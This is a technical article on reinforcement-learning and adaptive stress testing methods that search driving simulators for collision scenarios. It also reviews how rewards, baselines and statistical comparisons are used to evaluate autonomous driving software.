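# Reinforcement-learning search for collision scenarios in simulated tests of autonomous driving systems

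## How a driving simulation becomes a search for collisions

Reinforcement-learning search for collision scenarios is a way to test self-driving software in simulation. The software drives a simulated car towards a destination. A second program changes the surroundings during the drive, for instance by making another car brake or sending a pedestrian into the road, and learns by trial and error which changes lead to a crash. Engineers can then replay the crash and look for the fault that caused it.

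The autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software that drives, and the vehicle under test, or "ego vehicle" in many papers, is the simulated car. The test generator is the program that changes the car's surroundings. A scenario is a stretch of simulated driving, made up of the road, route, weather and light, and everything the other road users do over time.

Cars collide so seldom that recorded traffic contains very few dangerous moments, according to *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022). By 2020 at least five companies had driven more than 10,000 miles in California without a disengagement, meaning a handover to the human driver, but mostly in normal conditions. Those miles do not show what the car does when a child chases a ball into its lane. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021)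 describes the number of possible scenarios as "virtually infinite" and validation by mileage as infeasible. Regulators now accept some evidence from simulation. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, provides for validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

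Simulators make it safe to test crashes, but they can be slow. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, described scenarios with 32 attributes, such as road type and vehicle speed, which combine in more than 2³² ways. Simulating one scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes on their desktop computer. At 20 minutes each, running them all would take that computer over 160,000 years. Testers therefore need a search method to choose which scenarios to run.

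### The system under test

An ADS usually performs a chain of tasks. Localisation finds the car's position on a map, and perception detects the objects around it. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Apollo, an open-source ADS from Baidu, has separate modules for such tasks. TransFuser instead uses a neural network that combines camera images with lidar (laser range) data and predicts the path the car should take.

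The tests run in two open-source simulators, LGSVL (also known as SVL) and CARLA. LGSVL simulates the car and its sensors and connects directly to Apollo. CARLA renders towns with junctions, pedestrians and traffic lights, and has a public leaderboard of driving systems on which TransFuser once ranked first. Apollo is still used as a test subject. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it alongside another system, FrenetiX.

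Testing one part of the driving system by itself takes fewer resources than testing the whole system. An offline, or open-loop, test feeds stored images to a neural network and compares its output with the right answer. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three networks that steer from camera images, running each through 90 simulated scenarios both offline and in a closed loop. A network passed offline if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and passed in the closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed offline but failed in the closed loop. In one of them, the steering error stayed under one degree on every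 image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. The networks drove poorly, each failing the closed-loop test in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to a better system. Errors would probably still accumulate in a better system, because in any closed loop a system's mistakes affect its later inputs.

In a complete ADS, a perception error can also be harmless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of glare that hides the car ahead for a single camera frame, a gap that the object-tracking software will very likely fill. Even a lasting miss does harm only if the road ahead is dangerous at that moment. A list of perception errors can therefore overstate or understate the risk of a crash, which is why the search for collisions runs the whole system in a closed loop.

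### The test as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning requires the test to be formulated as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The learner is the test generator, not the ADS. The ADS is part of the environment that the learner acts on, along with the road and the physics of the cars. The generator can treat the ADS as a black box and observe only how the vehicle responds.

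*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023), built around Apollo and LGSVL, is a typical case. Its generator observes a state made up of camera images, lidar data and measurements from the vehicle. It then picks an action, such as adding a pedestrian who crosses the road. The simulation continues for a fixed time, and then the generator receives a reward and observes the new state. Each simulated drive is an episode, which ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, collides or stays stuck for too long.

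A policy is the rule by which the generator picks its actions: for each state, a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected total reward

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Its effect over a whole drive is considerable. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use $\gamma = 0.95$, episodes of at most 40 steps and a bonus of 30 for a collision of the kind they want. Seen from the first step, a bonus that arrives at the fortieth is worth $30 \times 0.95^{39}$, or about 4.

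The generator learns very little at first from a reward for collisions alone, because most early episodes contain no collision. Designers therefore add a running reward for danger. This reward may rise as the time-to-collision (the predicted number of seconds until two road users collide if they continue as they are) falls. It may instead follow a "collision probability", a score from 0 to 1 computed from the current distance and a required safety distance, though this is not a probability in the statistical sense. Both measures are proxies for collisions, so a generator might collect plenty of running reward by keeping a car close to the vehicle under test without ever hitting it.

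### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each entry, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the generator takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After every step the generator corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

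Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves.

Suppose the entry for "make the car ahead brake" is 2. The generator takes that action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best entry is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate of the action's value is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the entry halfway to that estimate, from 2 to 3.3. Over many updates, the entry for the action just before a collision rises first, then the entry for the action before that, until the table has high values for actions that lead to a collision several steps later.

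The table works well only if states recur. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a car at 12.41 metres per second and the same car at 12.42 could occupy separate rows, and nothing learned in one row would help in the other. Coarser categories would fix this but lose detail. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so what the generator learns about one state carries over to similar ones.

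Neural networks make the updates less stable, and DQN has two standard remedies. It stores past steps (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so that a run of nearly identical moments from one drive does not dominate the training. It also keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, and holds that copy fixed between occasional refreshes. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target

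$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the frozen copy. Without it, every correction to the network would shift the very target the network was approaching. DQN still needs a finite list of actions, since it has to find the maximum over all of them.

A generator that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep repeating the first actions that happened to work. The usual solution is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the generator acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Lu and colleagues started $\varepsilon$ at 1, lowered it to 0.2 over the first 10,000 observed states, and held it there until training stopped at 40,000. The generator therefore acts at random at the start, and a test with a short time budget may hardly get past that phase.

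### What the generator may change

Some generators only disturb an existing scenario, by adding noise to the sensor readings or slightly changing the movements of road users already in the scene. The rest of the scenario stays the same, and the aim is to find how small a disturbance can cause a crash.

Other studies control a single opposing vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues place one on a two-lane motorway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, where it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. An agent can quickly learn to choose among so few actions, but it can expose only the faults that one nearby car can provoke.

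The widest control is over the whole environment. DeepQTest has 142 actions, which include adding pedestrians and traffic vehicles (simulated vehicles that the ADS does not drive, called "NPC vehicles" in many papers). *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives an intermediate level of control, with 17 actions that affect a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather.

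More control creates more ways to cause crashes that are no use for evaluating the ADS. If a car swerves in a metre ahead of the vehicle under test, no driver could stop in time. Engineers need avoidable collisions, those that a competent driver or system could have prevented. Humeniuk and colleagues use a safe-distance formula to identify them. A collision counts as valid if the opposing vehicle leaves enough room when it cuts in or brakes, and the vehicle under test still hits it. Many earlier generators received the same reward for any crash, avoidable or not.

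### Learning step by step, or searching over whole scenarios

The genetic algorithm is an older alternative to reinforcement learning. It starts with a population of complete scenarios, each a list of numbers such as starting positions and speeds. It simulates and scores every scenario, keeps the better ones, mixes their numbers, changes a few at random and repeats. It scores a scenario only at the end of the drive. The scenario is also fixed in advance, so if the vehicle under test brakes earlier than expected, the other car still makes its planned moves.

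Giamattei and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both argue that a search over fixed scenarios copes badly with moving objects that should respond to the car, because it makes no use of what happens during the simulation. A learned policy can use that information to respond at every step.

The results in *Dynasto* complicate this plausible argument. In tests of two small driving controllers, a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of actions found more valid collisions than either random actions or a DQN that reacted at every step but was rewarded for any collision, valid or not. A DQN rewarded for valid collisions then beat the genetic algorithm. The reward seems to have mattered at least as much as the ability to react, though counting only valid collisions was bound to disadvantage the DQN trained to cause any collision. Humeniuk and colleagues got the best results by training the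 DQN first, then replaying its successful action sequences while a genetic algorithm varied the starting positions, lanes and speeds. For the same total budget, this found roughly 60% to 70% more valid collisions than the DQN alone.

### Random baselines and repeated runs

A count of collisions means little without a comparison, because almost any disturbance will cause a crash if the ADS is weak or the traffic dense enough. The minimum comparison is a random baseline, a test generator that picks its actions at random from the same list. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) describes a prize-winning 2009 paper that lacked such a baseline. The paper used a genetic method to repair software bugs, starting from 40 random candidates. In half of its cases, the method needed at most 41 evaluations on average, so it had typically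 found the repair among the random candidates, before any evolution took place.

Chance also affects every run. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, random testing finds its first failure after 24 tests in one run, 2 in another and 274 in a third. The mean, 100, is far from all three. Arcuri and Briand also reviewed 16 software-engineering papers from 2009 that used randomised methods, and found that about half ran each method only once.

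With repeated runs, a significance test can estimate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The Mann–Whitney U test, which Arcuri and Briand recommend, compares the runs by rank and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. Ranks and means can favor different methods. Random testing often succeeds early but occasionally takes extremely long, so a rival may need 15% fewer tests on average and still lose more than half of the head-to-head comparisons. For three or more methods, Giamattei and colleagues use the Friedman test to check whether any differ and Dunn's test to find which pairs do.

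With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so significance does not measure the size of a difference. The effect size Â12 measures it by estimating the chance that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B, with ties counted as half. Suppose three runs of A find 4, 6 and 7 collisions, and three runs of B find 3, 5 and 6. A scores higher in six of the nine pairings and ties in one, so Â12 is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. A value of 0.5 means no difference. When a lower score is better, as with time to first collision (how long a test runs before a collision), a value below 0.5 favours A.

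The average time to first collision can be misleading, because a run that reaches its time limit without a crash has no such time and is left out. This makes a method look better than it is if it rarely finds a collision but does so quickly. Arcuri and Briand advise comparing the share of successful runs first, and comparing times only if those shares are similar.

They also recommend thousands of runs when each run takes little computing, but full driving simulation takes a lot. Giamattei and colleagues ran three methods on three routes, 20 times each with a four-hour limit per run, for a total of 720 hours. A thousand repetitions instead of 20 would have taken about four years on one machine. Studies in this field commonly use 10 to 20 runs, which is enough to detect large differences but can easily be too few to detect small ones.

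Studies also differ in what they count as a run. In the experiments of Giamattei and colleagues, each run includes training, so 20 runs mean 20 generators trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues trained each generator beforehand and then ran the finished policy 20 times on each road. Their repetitions capture random variation between drives but not between training runs, which can make one DQN much better than another with identical settings. The random generator needs no training, so a comparison that excludes training time understates the total time the learned generator needs.

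## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Researchers first applied it in 2015 to prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars, with a pedestrian in place of the approaching aircraft.

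To keep contrived crashes, such as an oncoming car's last-moment swerve across the line, from dominating the search, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the generator a probability model of whatever can vary, such as sensor errors and the movements of other people. They call each of these variations a disturbance. The generator then looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

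$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as all collisions. The last-moment swerve is still allowed, but the model gives it a low probability, so a more ordinary sequence that also ends in a crash scores higher.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the failure sequence AST finds is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This is true only if the search has found the most probable sequence, and they warn that it can get stuck on a less probable one. The limit also applies only to individual sequences. A thousand sequences, each half as probable as the most probable one, are together 500 times as probable as it is, so AST does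 not estimate how often a vehicle crashes.

### The reward

The reward that Lee and colleagues use has three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a constant that is zero or positive, and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the episode came to a failure. The versions for cars set $R_E$ to zero, so a collision carries no penalty. The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the probability of a sequence is a product, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Lee and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, because discounted logarithms would not add up to the logarithm of the product.

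Take three invented drives, each with three disturbances:

| Drive | Probability of each disturbance | Product | Sum of logarithms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the pedestrian drifts off course | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.30 | collision |
| B: the pedestrian walks normally, then lunges | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | −4.82 | collision |
| C: the pedestrian walks normally throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | misses by 1 metre |

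The search ranks A above B, although two of B's three steps are more ordinary than any step in A. A generator rewarded only for collisions, like many of the attacking vehicles in other studies, would receive the same reward for both.

Drive C shows why the penalty for missing has to be large. If the penalty were the miss distance in metres, C would score −1.32, higher than both collisions. In the first experiment with cars, the penalty was 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre, which puts C at about −11,000. Almost any collision then scores higher than any miss, and probability only decides which collision scores highest. The part that grows with distance helps early in training, because the generator gets a higher score for the closer of two misses.

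### Tree search on aircraft

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. At each step, their generator therefore chooses a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determines the disturbance. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the list can be used in place of the hidden state.

Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible choices. From each point already in the tree, it follows the seed $x$ with the highest value of

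$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward after that choice so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The square root is large for seeds that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and then updates the averages along the path. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds new ones at a point only gradually, as its visits to that point accumulate.

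Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. They also tested random sampling on two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time, and it found none.

Some of these failures were useful. In one, the software instructed all three aircraft to keep the same vertical rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. In other failures, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just before they passed. Pilots do this very rarely, and even less often than the probability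 model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the effect of the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

### A pedestrian crossing

The first car experiment tested a much simpler system than a complete ADS. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. They adapted it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The adapted model ignored anyone still on the kerb, a weakness they deliberately left in for AST to exploit.

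The car approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every step the generator set six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, each in two directions. The probability model was a bell curve centred on zero for all six, so the expected case was a pedestrian moving at constant velocity and a sensor making no errors.

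Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Their neural network takes the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the generator draws its disturbances. Unlike a DQN, the network doesn't require a finite list of actions, but it does require access to the simulator's internal state, which tree search can do without.

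| Set-up | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

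A reward closer to zero is supposed to mean a more likely collision, and deep reinforcement learning did better than tree search in all three set-ups. Much of its lead comes from sensor noise, because tree search draws its disturbances from random seeds and can hardly ever get the noise to exactly zero. These small errors add up over a long drive. Deep reinforcement learning still does better when that noise is removed.

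The difference in simulator steps is smaller than it looks because Koren and colleagues multiplied the tree search average by 100, the number of runs they thought necessary for confidence in the result. A single tree search took on average about 4.9 million steps with the near pedestrian, 18,500 with the far pedestrian and 16 million with two pedestrians. The network still used only about a sixth as many steps with the near pedestrian and a sixteenth as many with two, but with the far pedestrian it used about 40 times as many. Tree search steps were also counted only until the first collision, whereas the network's were counted until its solution settled.

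There was no random baseline. One would have been especially useful for the far pedestrian, who should be hit simply by walking straight ahead. Any method that adds very little disturbance should find that collision, so finding it is weak evidence for either solver.

The reward in this experiment was $-\log(1+M)$ instead of the log-probability, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. With this reward, the search could prefer one large jolt to a much more probable series of small disturbances. One jolt of ten standard deviations receives a penalty of $\ln 11$, or 2.4, while ten disturbances of one standard deviation receive a total penalty of $10 \ln 2$, or 6.9. Under the bell curve, the jolt would lower the log-probability by $M^2/2$, or 50, and the ten small disturbances would lower it by only 5 in total.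 Koren and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the penalty for later disturbances. "Most likely" in their results therefore means the best score under this discounted reward.

### Many starting positions

The network worked only from the starting position it had trained on, but a car that starts 30 metres from the crossing may need a different sequence of disturbances from one that starts at 40. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaces the network with a recurrent one, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, so the method no longer needs the simulator's internal state. Each training drive starts from a random combination of five numbers: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the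 car's position and speed.

For comparison, Koren and Kochenderfer split each of the five ranges in half, which gives 32 boxes, and ran the other solvers from the centre of each box. Tree search found a collision from 21 of the 32 centres, the older network from 29, and recurrent networks trained separately for each centre from 30. The general network found one from 25. It found a collision in all 32 boxes when they sampled starting points throughout each box and kept the best result, but they ran the other solvers only from the centres.

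However, its collisions were more likely. Its best collision from a centre point scored −99, compared with −126 for the best of the separate recurrent networks. The reward here was $-M$, which gives the single jolt and the ten small disturbances the same score. The practical advantage is that one network replaces 32. Splitting each range into just three parts would require 243 separate networks.

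Each training step in a detailed simulator takes a lot of computation. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a collision in a crude simulator and then adapt it to a detailed one. Training in the detailed simulator begins near the end of the crude collision, where only a few steps remain, and the starting point moves earlier each time the generator succeeds. In one test, the crude simulator advanced in steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one in steps of 0.1 seconds. The best version of the method needed 15,230 detailed steps, compared with 44,800 for a direct search. It also used 25,600 crude steps, so the total number of steps was only slightly lower. The saving depends on crude steps needing much less computation than detailed ones.

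### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions AST found in the scenarios with one near pedestrian and with two pedestrians, so those collisions gave engineers nothing to fix. Only the scenario with the far pedestrian exposed a fault in the car, which should have looked beyond the kerb. Searching for the most probable collision does not solve this problem, because that collision can be unavoidable. A search for a single optimum is also unlikely to look for a second kind of crash after finding the first.

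Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to fix both problems by changing the reward. For unavoidable crashes they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions occur if everyone obeys them. RSS defines a safe distance and a proper response when the gap becomes too small. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the safe distance is

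$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ the most it may accelerate during that time, and $b$ the braking that the rules then require. Corso and colleagues set $b$ to 0.7 times gravity and $\rho$ to zero, because their simulated driver reacts without delay. At 11.2 metres per second, the safe distance is then 9.1 metres. With their limit on acceleration of 0.1 times gravity, a response time of one second would make it 22.5 metres. Such settings influence which crashes count as the car's fault.

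Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the drive. The fraction of improper steps also replaces the miss distance in the penalty, to steer the generator towards bad driving. (The printed formula subtracts this fraction, which would steer it away from bad driving, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

Corso and colleagues trained one generator with each reward on a scene with one pedestrian, then drew 1,000 sequences from each generator. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper driving, and in most collisions the improper driving took up more than a quarter of the drive. This increase is unsurprising because the reward depended on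 the same measure. One example collision is better evidence that the failures became more useful. In it, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

An added bonus for trajectory dissimilarity discourages the search from repeating similar crashes. The program divides each trajectory into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart, the dissimilarity is 2 metres. The bonus for a new failure is proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far.

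This test had two cars and two pedestrians, used tree search, and also counted near misses of less than half a metre as failures. Each reward produced 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

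With the original reward, the search found the same event 25 times, a pedestrian moving up to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, ten of the 25 failures pointed to possible faults in the driving, though the pedestrian still caused most of them. However, the bonus can also rank an unusual crash above a more probable one. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately, in different scenes and with different solvers, so it is unclear how well they would work together.

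Differential stress testing also filters out hopeless situations. Lee and colleagues run two simulators on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline system. The reward is higher when the system under test fails and the baseline avoids failure by a wide margin, and it also includes the log-probabilities of both runs. If the baseline avoids the collision, the situation was probably not hopeless. This isn't certain, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two systems behave differently.

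They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, in 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision when ACAS X was the system under test, compared with 39 when the roles were reversed. The near collisions came from 10 encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X was also the safer system in much larger random simulations. Developers of an ADS could compare a new version with the previous one in the same way.

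All these rewards except RSS's definition of fault rely on a probability model, which may not exist. When traffic vehicles choose between actions such as changing lane and braking, and react to one another, it's hard to estimate the probability of each combination of actions. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, drop probability from the reward. They asked people to label moments of simulated driving as dangerous or safe, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The generator controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and receives more reward for states that the network labels dangerous. When the network's prediction is uncertain, the reward instead uses a simple measure based on the gap to the car ahead.

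They compared this with a reward based on the gap alone, using a three-lane motorway. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of a failing drive spent breaking the RSS rules rose from 21% with the gap-only reward to 32%. This rise is more convincing than the one in the study by Corso and colleagues because RSS was not part of the reward. But the search now looks for drives with more dangerous moments rather than for likely collisions.

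### From simple drivers to commercial software

Most of the cars in these experiments followed the IDM or a small trained controller. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues instead tested perception software on 123 recorded scenes, with simulated rain added to the lidar data. The software failed if it lost or badly misplaced a vehicle, or if a prediction was off by at least 15 metres. In heavy rain, AST found failures in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for random sampling. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. The tests were offline, so they do not show whether the errors would have caused a crash.

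Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a closed loop. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the generator adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Under random errors from the same probability model, the IDM crashed in 40% of drives, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000. Results on the IDM are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find a crash in a mature system.

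AST trained for 1,000 drives, and the trained policy then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further drives. It also caused a collision in all 200 drives in which the cut-in happened five metres nearer or farther away. AST keeps its advantage over the random baseline even when training is included, because it took less time in total than the 2,000 random drives.

In a comparison by Warner and colleagues, AST did worse than diffusion-based failure sampling at its stated aim of finding likely collisions. The diffusion method repeatedly trains a generative network on the 30% of its own samples that came closest to a crash. It caused a collision in only about 3% of drives, but its collisions had an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. AST's collisions also tended to follow a single pattern. AST pushed the other vehicle's perceived position to the right before the collision,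 although only errors to the left were needed.

The size of the penalty seems to explain part of this. When Warner and colleagues cut the fixed penalty for a drive without a crash from 10,000 to 500 during tuning, the log-probability improved from −5,360 to −2,465, but the collision rate fell from 96% to 45%. A large penalty makes the generator find crashes reliably, but it also discourages searching for more probable crashes when that risks finding none.

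Some crashes were still unavoidable with the commercial planner. The diffusion method found nine collisions in 300 drives, and avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They give no such breakdown for the collisions AST found, which were far more numerous.

Other recent work has applied AST to ships, as in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), and to city traffic. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) use tree search to steer one vehicle through simulated traffic in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. Instead of an explicit probability, their reward combines a bonus for new kinds of collision with penalties for harsh or unnatural driving.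 The search caused a collision in 85% of runs, compared with 76% without the penalties. The surrounding vehicles follow a version of the IDM. When the steered vehicle also followed that model, without any search, there were no collisions. The experiment shows that the search can produce varied crashes on real street layouts, but it did not test a separate ADS or compare the search with random steering.

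## Training another vehicle to hit the car under test

In other studies, the learner drives a single opposing vehicle, the attacker, and earns reward for hitting the vehicle under test or getting close to it. The learner usually controls the attacker's steering, throttle and brakes. Unlike AST, this approach needs no probability model of other road users, so nothing in the basic design discourages reckless driving.

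### An attacker as a benchmark

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed comparing collision-avoidance systems by how each fares against an optimal attacker. They argue that random or scripted obstacles can easily miss the situations that defeat one particular system, whereas a learner adapts to the system it faces. An attacker could aim to hit the vehicle under test, make it hit something else, or push it off its route by provoking evasive manoeuvres. Their experiment covered only direct hits, with the reward

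$$R_t = 200\,\eta_t - d_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two cars.

The cars drove in TORCS, a racing simulator, on an urban road with three other vehicles. A DQN cannot output continuous values for steering, throttle and brakes, so Behzadan and Munir used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In DDPG, one neural network outputs the controls and another estimates the total reward that will follow.

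They trained attackers against two drivers. One had itself learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning. The other, Olethros, comes with TORCS and uses model-predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the car's motion. The journal version by Behzadan and Munir gives these averages over 100 runs:

| Measure | Olethros | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes until the attacker's policy settled | 470 | 890 |
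| Total reward of the trained attacker | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Time to first collision | 22.4 s | 51.3 s |
| Damage | 44.7% | 46.4% |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver resists direct attacks better, because the attacker took longer to train and to hit it. The attacker's total reward suggests the opposite, but it is hard to interpret. Distance can only lower the reward, so no step can earn more than 200, and a total of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps in collision. The attacker was apparently collecting the collision bonus many times per drive, perhaps by staying in contact.

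The time to first collision is also ambiguous, because a faster car takes longer to catch even if it is no better at avoiding collisions. There is no evidence that the attackers were optimal, since DDPG can converge to a mediocre policy. The longer training might reflect a harder learning problem rather than a safer driver.

### Keeping the attacker in front

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, pointed out that the attacker in Behzadan and Munir's examples came up from behind at high speed, so the vehicle under test could hardly have escaped and the attacker would be to blame for the crash. In Kuutti et al.'s set-up, the vehicle under test follows the attacker along a straight motorway, and the attacker controls only its own acceleration. The only possible collision is therefore the vehicle under test running into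 the back of the attacker.

The attacker observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed, and the headway $h$, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. Its reward is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{1}{h},\, 100\right)$$

At 30 metres per second, a gap of 60 metres is a headway of two seconds and gives a reward of 0.5, while a gap of 15 metres gives a reward of 2. The attacker may brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it must stay within a fixed speed range.

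Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks meant to keep a two-second headway, one trained by imitating a driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in an earlier ten-hour test behind a lead car with scripted manoeuvres. The imitation network had looked safer in that test because its minimum headway was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the other network.

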